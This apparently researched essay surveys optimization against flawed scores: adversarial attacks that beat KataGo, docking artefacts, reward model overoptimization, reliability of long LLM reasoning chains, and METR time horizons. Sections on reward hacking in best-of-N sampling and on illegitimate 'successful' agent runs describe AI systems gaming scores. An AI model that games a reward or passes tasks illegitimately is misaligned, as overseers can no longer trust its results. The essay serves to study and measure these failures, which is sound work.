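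The games show why it takes so much search to correct the error. In games it lost, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. A search can correct this estimate only if it reaches the capture or an earlier position where the network's evaluation reflects the danger. But the number of possible lines grows exponentially with their length. If the search considered five plausible moves in every position, 10 million visits would take it only about five moves deeper than 4,096 visits. The policy presumably makes this worse, because the network that rates the ring as safe also guides which moves the search explores, and it gives low priority to moves that defend a group it rates as safe.

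Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same opponent won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the strategy by studying the opponent's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same player also won after giving the bot nine free stones. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

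### Defences that stopped known attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the improved networks, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two others. In one of these, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other used a different type of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that the program might misjudge large rings because it uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which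 can relate distant parts of the board directly, to professional strength.

None of the three withstood a newly trained opponent. The table gives results for opponents that use rings. The figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Program | Defence | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
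| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
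| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each program in the table still had a weakness that someone could find, but the rows do not rank the defences, because the opponents differ and some trained for longer than others. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, yet the last attacker won 42% of its games, using about a quarter of the defender's training computation. The variations in the rings look trivial to a human player, but the defender did not generalize from one to the next.

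Defensive training and search together worked better than either alone. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the nine-round defender, beat it in 81% of games when the defender searched with 512 visits, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. The original KataGo had lost nearly every game at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In what they call the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating an earlier board position then forbids the recapture it needs. The opponent won 91% of games this way against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so KataGo had the exact rule available and still misjudged its consequences.

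*ResTNet* (2024) combines both types of network in one program, and reports that this significantly lowered the success rate of an existing ring attack, which had averaged 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind as more robust but still vulnerable. A lower success rate for an existing attack is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, since KataGo's own training had reduced one attack's success rate to zero, but the attack worked again after it was retrained.

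With the type of network largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only meets an opponent with its own strengths and blind spots may never reach the positions that would expose those blind spots. Its value estimate can then be excellent on positions from its own games but badly wrong on a whole class of others. These errors are correlated, unlike the independent errors behind the optimizer's curse. When the network misjudges a ring, it also misjudges most of the positions a few moves later, so averaging thousands of evaluations does not cancel the error. An opponent that searches for mistakes needs to find only one, and the program will mostly repeat it even if it searches longer with the same estimate.

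### Molecules that exploit the score by accident

A library of a billion molecules will contain some that a computer program wrongly scores as binding well to a protein, even though nobody designed them to do so. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, and docking is a fast way to estimate how well a molecule fits. The program places a three-dimensional model of the molecule in the pocket in many positions and shapes. For each one, it estimates the binding energy from electrical attraction, contact between the surfaces and the energy needed to remove the surrounding water. The best result becomes the molecule's score. The program relies on rough approximations because it may have to evaluate hundreds of thousands of arrangements for each of a billion molecules.

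*Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) reports that the number of molecules suppliers offer has grown from 3.5 million to more than 29 billion since 2016. Nearly all are made only when someone orders them. A laboratory can usually afford to make and test only a few hundred, so it relies on the score to choose which ones.

Lyu and colleagues docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins, then drew random subsets of different sizes. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules rose steadily with every tenfold increase in library size. The optimizer's curse alone would raise the top scores in this way, so the increase doesn't prove that the molecules were better. But for two of the proteins, chemists had made and tested about 500 molecules from across the range of scores. The share that bound to the protein rose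 with the score and then reached a plateau. Larger libraries contained more molecules, and a greater variety of them, in that plateau.

The very best scores improved faster than the rest as the library grew. Lyu and colleagues inspected the molecules responsible and found that their scores reflected flaws in the scoring method rather than an unusually good fit. Some had been bent into shapes that would take too much energy to hold, and others had the wrong electrical charges or too small a penalty for losing their surrounding water. Against one protein, with 1.3 billion molecules docked, more than 98 of the top 100 had their hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Such artefacts were almost absent beyond the top 100,000.

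Nobody had worried about these artefacts before because smaller libraries contained too few of them to crowd out the sound molecules. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 exploits a flaw and outranks every sound molecule, and the laboratory can test only the top 100, whatever the size of the library. A library of a million then contains ten artefacts, which take up a tenth of the top 100. At the same rate, a library of a billion contains 10,000, which fill the top 100.

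The artefacts are hard to remove in advance because they are too rare to appear in the small trial screens people run to check a score, and they change from one protein to the next. Lyu and colleagues suggest choosing molecules from a wider range of ranks. In simulations, they took 20 molecules from each of five bands, the lowest covering ranks 100,001 to 1 million. For large libraries, artefacts then made up between a quarter and a half of the 100 chosen molecules, instead of all of them. Rescoring the top molecules with a different program should also help, since its flaws are unlikely to favour exactly the same molecules.

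Lyu and colleagues distinguish these artefacts from ordinary scoring errors, which make many molecules look somewhat better than they are. Ordinary errors occur throughout the high ranks, so skipping the top-ranked molecules doesn't avoid them.

### Why larger libraries still produced better drugs candidates

Larger libraries have yielded more real binders, even though artefacts at the top of the list might be expected to reduce the number. The clearest evidence concerns AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports hit rates, meaning the share of tested molecules that worked, of 2% from a library of 99 million, 25% from 1.7 billion and 37% from 13.2 billion. The screen of 1.7 billion comes from a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues on library size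 and the scale of testing, for which chemists made and tested 1,521 molecules.

Hit rates depend on how strong an effect counts as a hit and on which molecules researchers choose to test, so a matched comparison is more informative. Mailhot and colleagues compared 187 tested molecules from the largest library with the 187 top-scoring tested molecules from the library of 1.7 billion. They found 27 inhibitors that work at concentrations below 13 micromolar from the largest library and 11 from the smaller one. The strongest inhibitor from the largest library was almost four times as potent as the strongest from the smaller one.

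Both findings can be true because the artefacts and the useful molecules occupy different parts of the ranking. Mailhot and colleagues found that hit rates for AmpC were highest starting around the top one in 250,000, while in their experience artefacts start to appear within the top one in a million. Between those ranks lie about 5,000 molecules in a library of 1.7 billion and about 40,000 in one of 13.2 billion. The number of suspect molecules ranked above these grows just as fast, from 1,700 to about 13,000. A chemist who takes only the top 100 sees only suspect molecules in either library. Chemists who choose from the whole range have eight times as many sound candidates in the larger library, so they can be more selective.

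The researchers considered only negatively charged molecules, because AmpC binds almost nothing else. In the earlier screen, this rule had excluded fewer than 4% of the 727 molecules in the top-scoring group, and most of those had scored well because of flaws in the score. The researchers also discarded molecules with poorly matched hydrogen bonds, grouped similar ones together and inspected the remaining candidates by eye. The improved hit rates therefore came from searching a larger library with a score and then filtering the results using information that the score does not include, so they do not show that the score alone would be enough for a library that large.

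The result for another protein was less striking. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues, 2026) reported an overall hit rate of 17% with both 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules. The larger library yielded much stronger binders, the best at least 14 times as strong, but the team had tested only 34 molecules from the smaller one. The initial laboratory test also needed checking, because two of the eight molecules from the smaller library that passed it had done so by clumping into particles, which can interfere with many proteins without fitting any of them.

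Searching less thoroughly sometimes gave better hits. Mailhot and colleagues' program, ChemSTEP, avoids docking a whole library by repeatedly docking molecules that resemble earlier high scorers. When they stopped it before it had found all the high scorers, the hit rate was at least as good, and it was higher for the most potent inhibitors. They suggest that such a search reaches large families of similar high-scoring molecules first, and that these families are more promising. A molecule's high rank may be less likely to be a fluke if similar molecules also score well.

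### Reward models and the rise and fall of quality

Language model developers face the same problem with scores learned from human judgement. A reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices between answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers can use it to train the language model by reinforcement learning, or leave the language model unchanged and use best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that a larger N raises the chance of generating a strong answer, but also of generating one that exploits an error in the reward model.

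*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this trade-off. Consulting human judges thousands of times is too expensive, so they used a large reward model's score as the true score. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences and used them as proxies to select answers. As they optimized harder, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

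For best-of-N sampling, a simple curve fitted the gain in true score:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-N, that divergence is about ln N − (N − 1)/N. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d × (α − β × ln d). Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks.

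The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If a proxy's curve peaks at 100 answers, ten answers give 86% of the largest possible gain, 1,000 give 92% and 10,000 give 74%, and the gain does not vanish until about five million. Using ten times too many or too few answers loses little of the gain because d grows slowly with N. Reinforcement learning lacks this limit, since each update can take the model further from its starting point.

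These were small models by current standards, and the "truth" was itself a neural network, so the constants are only of historical interest. Other work found the same turning point with noisy preferences. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Dubois and colleagues (2023) added noise to 25% of their preference labels, about as much as people disagree in practice, and that performance fell once N exceeded 16.

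### How many answers to sample

If a reward model ranked every answer correctly, there would be no need to limit how many answers best-of-N samples. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a model is always the best choice for best-of-N, although a less accurate one can be better for reinforcement learning. If the ranking is imperfect, the right number of samples depends on how the errors are distributed.

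*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions on the distribution of scores, true quality changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Anyone who can measure true quality at a few settings can therefore find the best strength of selection fairly easily. The paper also proposes choosing the number of answers at random from a Poisson distribution. The average of that distribution can be any positive number, so the strength of selection can be adjusted more finely than with a fixed whole number of answers.

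For questions with a right answer, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With many samples, the result depends on the extremes of the two groups, and their averages hardly matter. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and that correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

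| Answers sampled | Average best score among correct answers | Average best score among wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

The reward model scores correct answers higher on average, so using it to choose among ten answers helps. Correct and wrong answers draw level at a little over 50 answers, and beyond that the model increasingly selects wrong ones. The paper derives a warning sign that needs only the scores, so a developer could stop sampling without knowing which answers are correct. The warning sign is meant for cases where the scores separate into two groups, and the paper leaves open what happens when wrong answers score higher on average.

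Another approach is to sample many answers but rely less on the top score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. As the number of sampled actions grew, selection increasingly favoured actions with inflated scores. The researchers then fixed the number at 75 and drew one action at random, favouring higher scores, instead of always taking the highest. They varied how strongly the draw favoured high scores across 60 cases. No setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and they call the benefit modest. Like picking lower-ranked molecules in drug screening, this method works well only if the errors are concentrated among the top scores.

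### When to stop optimizing

Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a rule for when to stop training on a proxy reward and prove that it works. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. In a finite world, the possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy through the shape in the direction of the proxy. The true reward also increases as long as its direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of movement.

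The true reward can start to fall once the policy reaches a face of the shape. There the policy can't go further in the direction of the proxy, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward, in which case moving along it lowers the true reward. If the true reward is known to be within, say, 30 degrees of the proxy, stopping when the direction of travel reaches 60 degrees from the proxy guarantees that training never lowered the true reward.

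The rule protects against the worst reward function within the permitted angle, so it will often stop earlier than necessary. It also requires knowing that angle, which can't be calculated from the proxy alone, so someone has to compare the proxy with the true goal or assume how different they could be. The warning sign for best-of-N has a similar limitation, because it relies on the assumption that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

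### Which failures data or a penalty can repair

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, the score is the true value plus noise, as in the optimizer's curse. In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks the true value in ordinary cases but not in the unusual cases that strong selection reaches. The paper also treats separately the case of an opponent who exploits the score, as in Go.

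When a score's errors are random noise, the best-scoring option tends to be worse than its score suggests, but searching further does no harm. In the earlier example of 100 options with errors as large as the real differences, the best-scoring option was still 1.8 standard deviations better than average, and with 10,000 options it would be 2.7 better. More data reduces the noise, and halving the errors would raise the result for 100 options from 1.8 to 2.2. Penalizing candidates with noisier estimates also helps, for the same reason that shrinking those estimates does.

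In the example of right and wrong answers, each group's scores follow an ordinary bell curve, even at the extremes, but true quality still falls because the scores of wrong answers vary more. Noise is therefore harmless in this sense only if it is about equally large for good and bad candidates, which is worth checking before increasing N.

When the relationship itself breaks down, more data of the same kind helps little. KataGo's training included an enormous number of games, but self-play rarely reached the positions where its estimate failed. Data from the cases that the search reaches is more useful. Starting fewer than one training game in a thousand from ring positions was enough to stop a known attack, and chemists can correct a docking score once they have found a particular artefact. Each repair covers the failures that someone has already found, and a new variation of the ring or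 a new protein may reveal others. In the nine-round arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

A penalty for straying from familiar cases keeps the search where the score has evidence behind it, so nobody has to find the failures first. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this idea to best-of-N without changing the reward model. It adapts methods that reward agents for exploring the unfamiliar, using them to penalize unfamiliar answers instead. Another common method is to score each answer with several reward models and distrust the answers on which the models disagree, but the same paper cites evidence that this reduces the problem without eliminating it. Models trained on similar data can agree on a score because they make the same mistake.

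Such penalties reduce the damage by keeping the search near the familiar region, so they can't find good options outside it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that penalizing distance from the original language model acted much like stopping training early, and did not raise the true score that their models reached at a given distance. A penalty also does little to help a Go program, which can avoid unfamiliar positions on its own turns but can't stop an opponent from steering towards them.

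## Long chains of reasoning in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, so a long answer is a long chain of dependent steps. In March 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued against such models for this reason, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", which Sinha and colleagues cite. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and no later token can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is the p^n rule with tokens as the steps.

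The arithmetic is correct, but like that rule it assumes constant accuracy, independent errors and no correction. If one token in a thousand were a fatal error, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models often write correct answers of that length, so either fatal errors are much rarer than one in a thousand or the models correct many of their mistakes.

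### How a model's own errors affect its next step

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each paired with an integer between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The prompt supplies both the knowledge and the plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

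Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That implies an average accuracy of at most about 95% per turn, so accuracy fell after the first turn.

Accuracy could have fallen because the text was getting longer, or because it now contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even in the largest models. They call this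 self-conditioning. It may happen because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate was too optimistic for these models. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer behaved differently. The Qwen3 thinking models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One reason may be that their training rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another may be that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier history also helped ordinary models, which supports the second explanation. Telling ordinary models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

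Written reasoning also made much longer chains possible within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words' values a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models, including the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could handle more than six. With it, as of September 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the p^n rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so these figures are a poor guide to the current limit.

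### Chains of harder problems

Reasoning models have more trouble with chains of hard problems than with chains of simple additions. *R-HORIZON* (2025) linked competition mathematics problems so that a number in each one depended on the answer to the previous one. An attempt counted as correct only if every answer was right.

DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. If its errors were independent, it would solve five in a row about 51% of the time, but it did so 24.6% of the time. Qwen3-235B-Thinking came close to the rate expected from independent errors on the 2024 competition (69.2% against about 72%) but fell far below it on the 2025 one (29.2% against about 67%).

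The models in this study often checked their work on the current problem but rarely went back to find a mistake in an earlier one. They also divided their effort badly among the problems, and many stopped before reaching the last. Training a small model on linked pairs reduced the shortfall, raising its success rate on linked pairs from the 2024 competition from 16.4% to 34.1%. The same kind of training on single problems raised it only to 16.7%.

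A more pessimistic theory treats reasoning errors like errors in a weather forecast, which grow at every step. *Limited Reasoning Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a maximum useful length for a reasoning chain on this assumption. If existing errors grow by 10% per step, cutting the variance of the new noise tenfold adds at most about 12 steps. Under LeCun's formula, a tenfold cut in the error rate makes the chain ten times as long. The growth rate is an assumption of the theory, and the linked problems don't show which formula is closer to the truth. The paper's proposed remedy would make sense under either formula. When uncertainty builds up, the system has the model summarise its progress, discards the rest of the history and restarts from the summary.

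### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this idea to its limit by having the model start afresh at every step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, models had to write out the entire solution, and their success rate collapsed beyond five or six disks, or about 60 moves. The paper used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

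The system calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Even so, at one error per thousand moves, the chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake would be practically zero.

The system therefore puts each move to a vote. It asks the model the same question repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

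1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This holds because every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong exchanged, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image.

At p = 0.99, a lead of k votes therefore gives odds of 99^k to 1 in favour of the right answer. A lead of three gives odds of about 970,000 to 1, so a chain of a million steps has a 36% chance of being entirely right. A lead of four gives odds of about 96 million to 1, which raises that chance to 99%. The table shows the lead needed for at least a 90% chance that the whole chain is right.

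| Accuracy of a single reply | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 23 | 40 | 57 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 99% | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the model is fairly accurate, making the chain a thousand times longer adds only a few votes per step. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, where p is the model's accuracy on a single vote and k is the lead an answer needs to win. For a million steps, that is about 4 votes per step at 99% accuracy and about 200 at 60%.

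Voting keeps the total cost low only if each call covers very few moves. If each call had to produce 100 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only 37% of replies would be entirely correct, and by the paper's formula the total cost would be about 2.7 times as high. With 1,000 moves per call, it would be about 23,000 times as high, because almost no reply would be free of errors.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and required each move to lead by three votes. All 1,048,575 moves were correct. This result is the clearest counterexample to the claim that errors must ruin a long chain of language-model steps, though it depended as much on the procedure around the model as on the model itself.

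### Steps on which voting fails

The procedure requires someone to break the task into small steps in advance. Here the prompt contained a complete strategy, and a short computer program could have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose this puzzle to study how reliably a model can carry out a plan, and they leave open how many important problems people or models can break into such small steps.

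Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any single wrong one, and errors on repeated attempts to be mostly independent. In a trial on 10,000 random positions, two separate runs never both erred on the same one. In the full task, however, the first two replies were both wrong more often than independence would predict, especially when the system accepted very long replies or repaired badly formatted ones. Accuracy fell to around 90% once a reply passed about 700 tokens. The system therefore discarded any reply that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, and asked again. One step still took 18 rounds to settle.

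*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle on which voting stops working before solutions reach 200 moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces on a single row must swap places by sliding into an empty cell or jumping over a piece of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé again supplied the strategy, made a separate call for each move and required a three-vote lead. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 76% of runs with 11 pieces of each colour (143 moves), 16% with 12 (168 moves) and none with 13 (195 moves).

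Most steps had an error rate near zero, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, and usually in the same way. For example, when a red piece joined a long row of red pieces, o4-mini tended to leave one out of the new position. More voting makes errors on these steps more likely. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, the right answer wins 23% of the time when winning requires a lead of three votes, and under 2% when it requires a lead of ten. Each call receives only the current position, so later calls can't repair the mistake.

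Which steps are hard seems to depend on the model and on how the puzzle represents the position. Different models mostly failed on different steps, so a vote among several models might avoid some failures. With stepwise voting, GPT-5.2 failed every run with 15 pieces of each colour but completed 96% with 16, even though 16 requires a longer chain of steps. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that giving each piece its own label would prevent many of the errors, as numbering the disks does in the Towers of Hanoi.

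Their own remedy is to give the model slightly more context. If the first replies disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. The system rejects predictions that contradict the moves it has already accepted, then chooses the current move by a vote among the rest. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces from zero to 76%, and GPT-5.2's with 15 pieces from zero to 100%, although o4-mini used almost five times as many tokens. GPT-5.2 got the hardest step with 15 pieces right half the time when its prediction started at that step, but every time when its prediction started two or three moves earlier.

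A history of correct steps can therefore help, just as earlier mistakes hurt performance in the running-sum task. The method still relies on disagreement between replies to identify hard steps. With 17 pieces, GPT-5.2 often gave the same wrong answer in every initial reply, and Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 replies per step to expose the disagreement. A formal proof checker doesn't have this weakness, because it rejects an invalid step however often a model repeats it.

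### Time horizons for realistic tasks

Most work, unlike a puzzle, doesn't have steps that anyone can count, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that relates success to task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 80%. Neither horizon measures how long an agent can work unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

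GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a page that tracks these results, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, after METR corrected an earlier estimate of about 14.5 hours. The page gives a doubling time for the horizon of about 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days), or roughly a sevenfold increase per year.

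Models have since become too capable for the test to measure well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As of October 2026, Metavert lists no horizon for several newer models. The 12-hour figure is therefore well below the horizons of the best current models. Success rates on the longest tasks may also be overstated, because reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate.

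Time horizons are reported less often at 80% reliability than at 50%. Metavert notes that METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no 80% figure. The 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, which suggests that the ratio between them stays roughly constant as models improve. Estimating an agent's 80% horizon from its 50% horizon requires a theory of how success declines with task length.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

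The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest such theory in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which showed that METR's data fit a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task may consist of many steps, and failure at any of them could end the attempt.

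Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data and doubted that a two-day task is just a longer version of a two-hour one. Hamilton's model adds a parameter, K, and gives an agent with a 50% horizon of T a probability of 0.5^((t/T)^K) of succeeding on a task of length t. This is Ord's half-life model when K = 1. Values of K below 1, which mean that the failure rate falls as the task goes on, fitted the data better. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

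*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation, which fits the data about as well as a constant failure rate does. It treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, much as a chess rating measures a player's strength. In the simplest version, the chance of success is T/(T + t), where t is the task's length and T is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This explanation doesn't require the task to be a series of equally risky steps.

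The table applies all three models to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The value K = 0.6 is only an illustration.

| Model | 1-hour task | 4-hour task | 48-hour task | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant failure rate | 94% | 79% | 6% | 3.9 hours |
| Falling failure rate (K = 0.6) | 86% | 70% | 20% | 1.8 hours |
| Length as difficulty | 92% | 75% | 20% | 3.0 hours |

The models give the same 50% horizon by construction, but their 80% horizons vary by a factor of two. At 99% reliability, the horizon would be about 10 minutes under the first model and 37 seconds under the second. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the method. Readers can't safely estimate the horizon at high reliability from the published 50% figures.

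A failure rate that falls with task length could arise because some tasks suit an agent and others don't, even if its reliability never changes during a run. The analyses compare success on tasks of different lengths and don't use the time at which a run went wrong, so they don't show whether an agent becomes more reliable as it works. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that tasks do differ in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate for GPT-5 was therefore largely an average over tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't.

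### Runs that go wrong in bursts

Even on a single task, failures may not spread evenly over time. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes several studies that recorded whole runs as well as their final results. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models manage a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens per run. The more capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. The meltdowns had no clear link to when the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up.

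Two studies of coding agents found similar clustering. *Strained Coherence* (2026), by Pandya and colleagues, reports measurable signs of trouble before a run fails. *Coherence Collapse* (2026), by Kim and colleagues, analysed 16,758 recorded runs and found that failures concentrate at one stage, after the agent has located the right part of the code. Chen and colleagues conclude that the assumption of independent errors at each step is a useful baseline but is not confirmed by the evidence, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers a collapse.

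How far one can trust a run that has gone well so far depends on whether the risk of failure changes over time. Suppose 20% of runs fail within the first hour and the rest never fail. Then 80% of runs will complete a one-hour task, and 80% will complete a ten-hour one. If the failure rate were constant, an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete only 11% of ten-hour tasks. In the first case, it would be worth watching for early signs of trouble and restarting the runs that show them. In the second, a restarted run would face the same hourly risk as before, so restarting would only lose finished work.

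### Decisions whose evidence lies ahead

In the running-sum task and both puzzles, the model has all the information it needs to get the next step right. But for many choices in real projects, only later work shows which option was better. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 502 such choices from recorded runs in software engineering and machine-learning research. Some came from pairs of attempts at the same task that took different directions, one of which succeeded. The others came from single runs in which an agent took one direction, failed, and then completed the task another way. Each model received the work up to the decision and chose between two directions.

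Each model answered every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and got credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. Another model sorted the questions by how far ahead an observer would have to see to tell which direction was better. The 14 models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible, but 21.0%, about the same as guessing, when the answer depended on a completed check or more substantial later work.

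More reasoning barely helped. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 0.2 percentage points and the related GPT-5.6 Luna's rose by 2.2. Both models wrote the most reasoning on the questions with the most distant evidence, where they were least accurate. The extra reasoning may have been a response to the difficulty of these questions, but the models couldn't infer from the available text what the later work would reveal. Stepwise voting would presumably not help either, since it only finds the answer that a model is already most likely to give.

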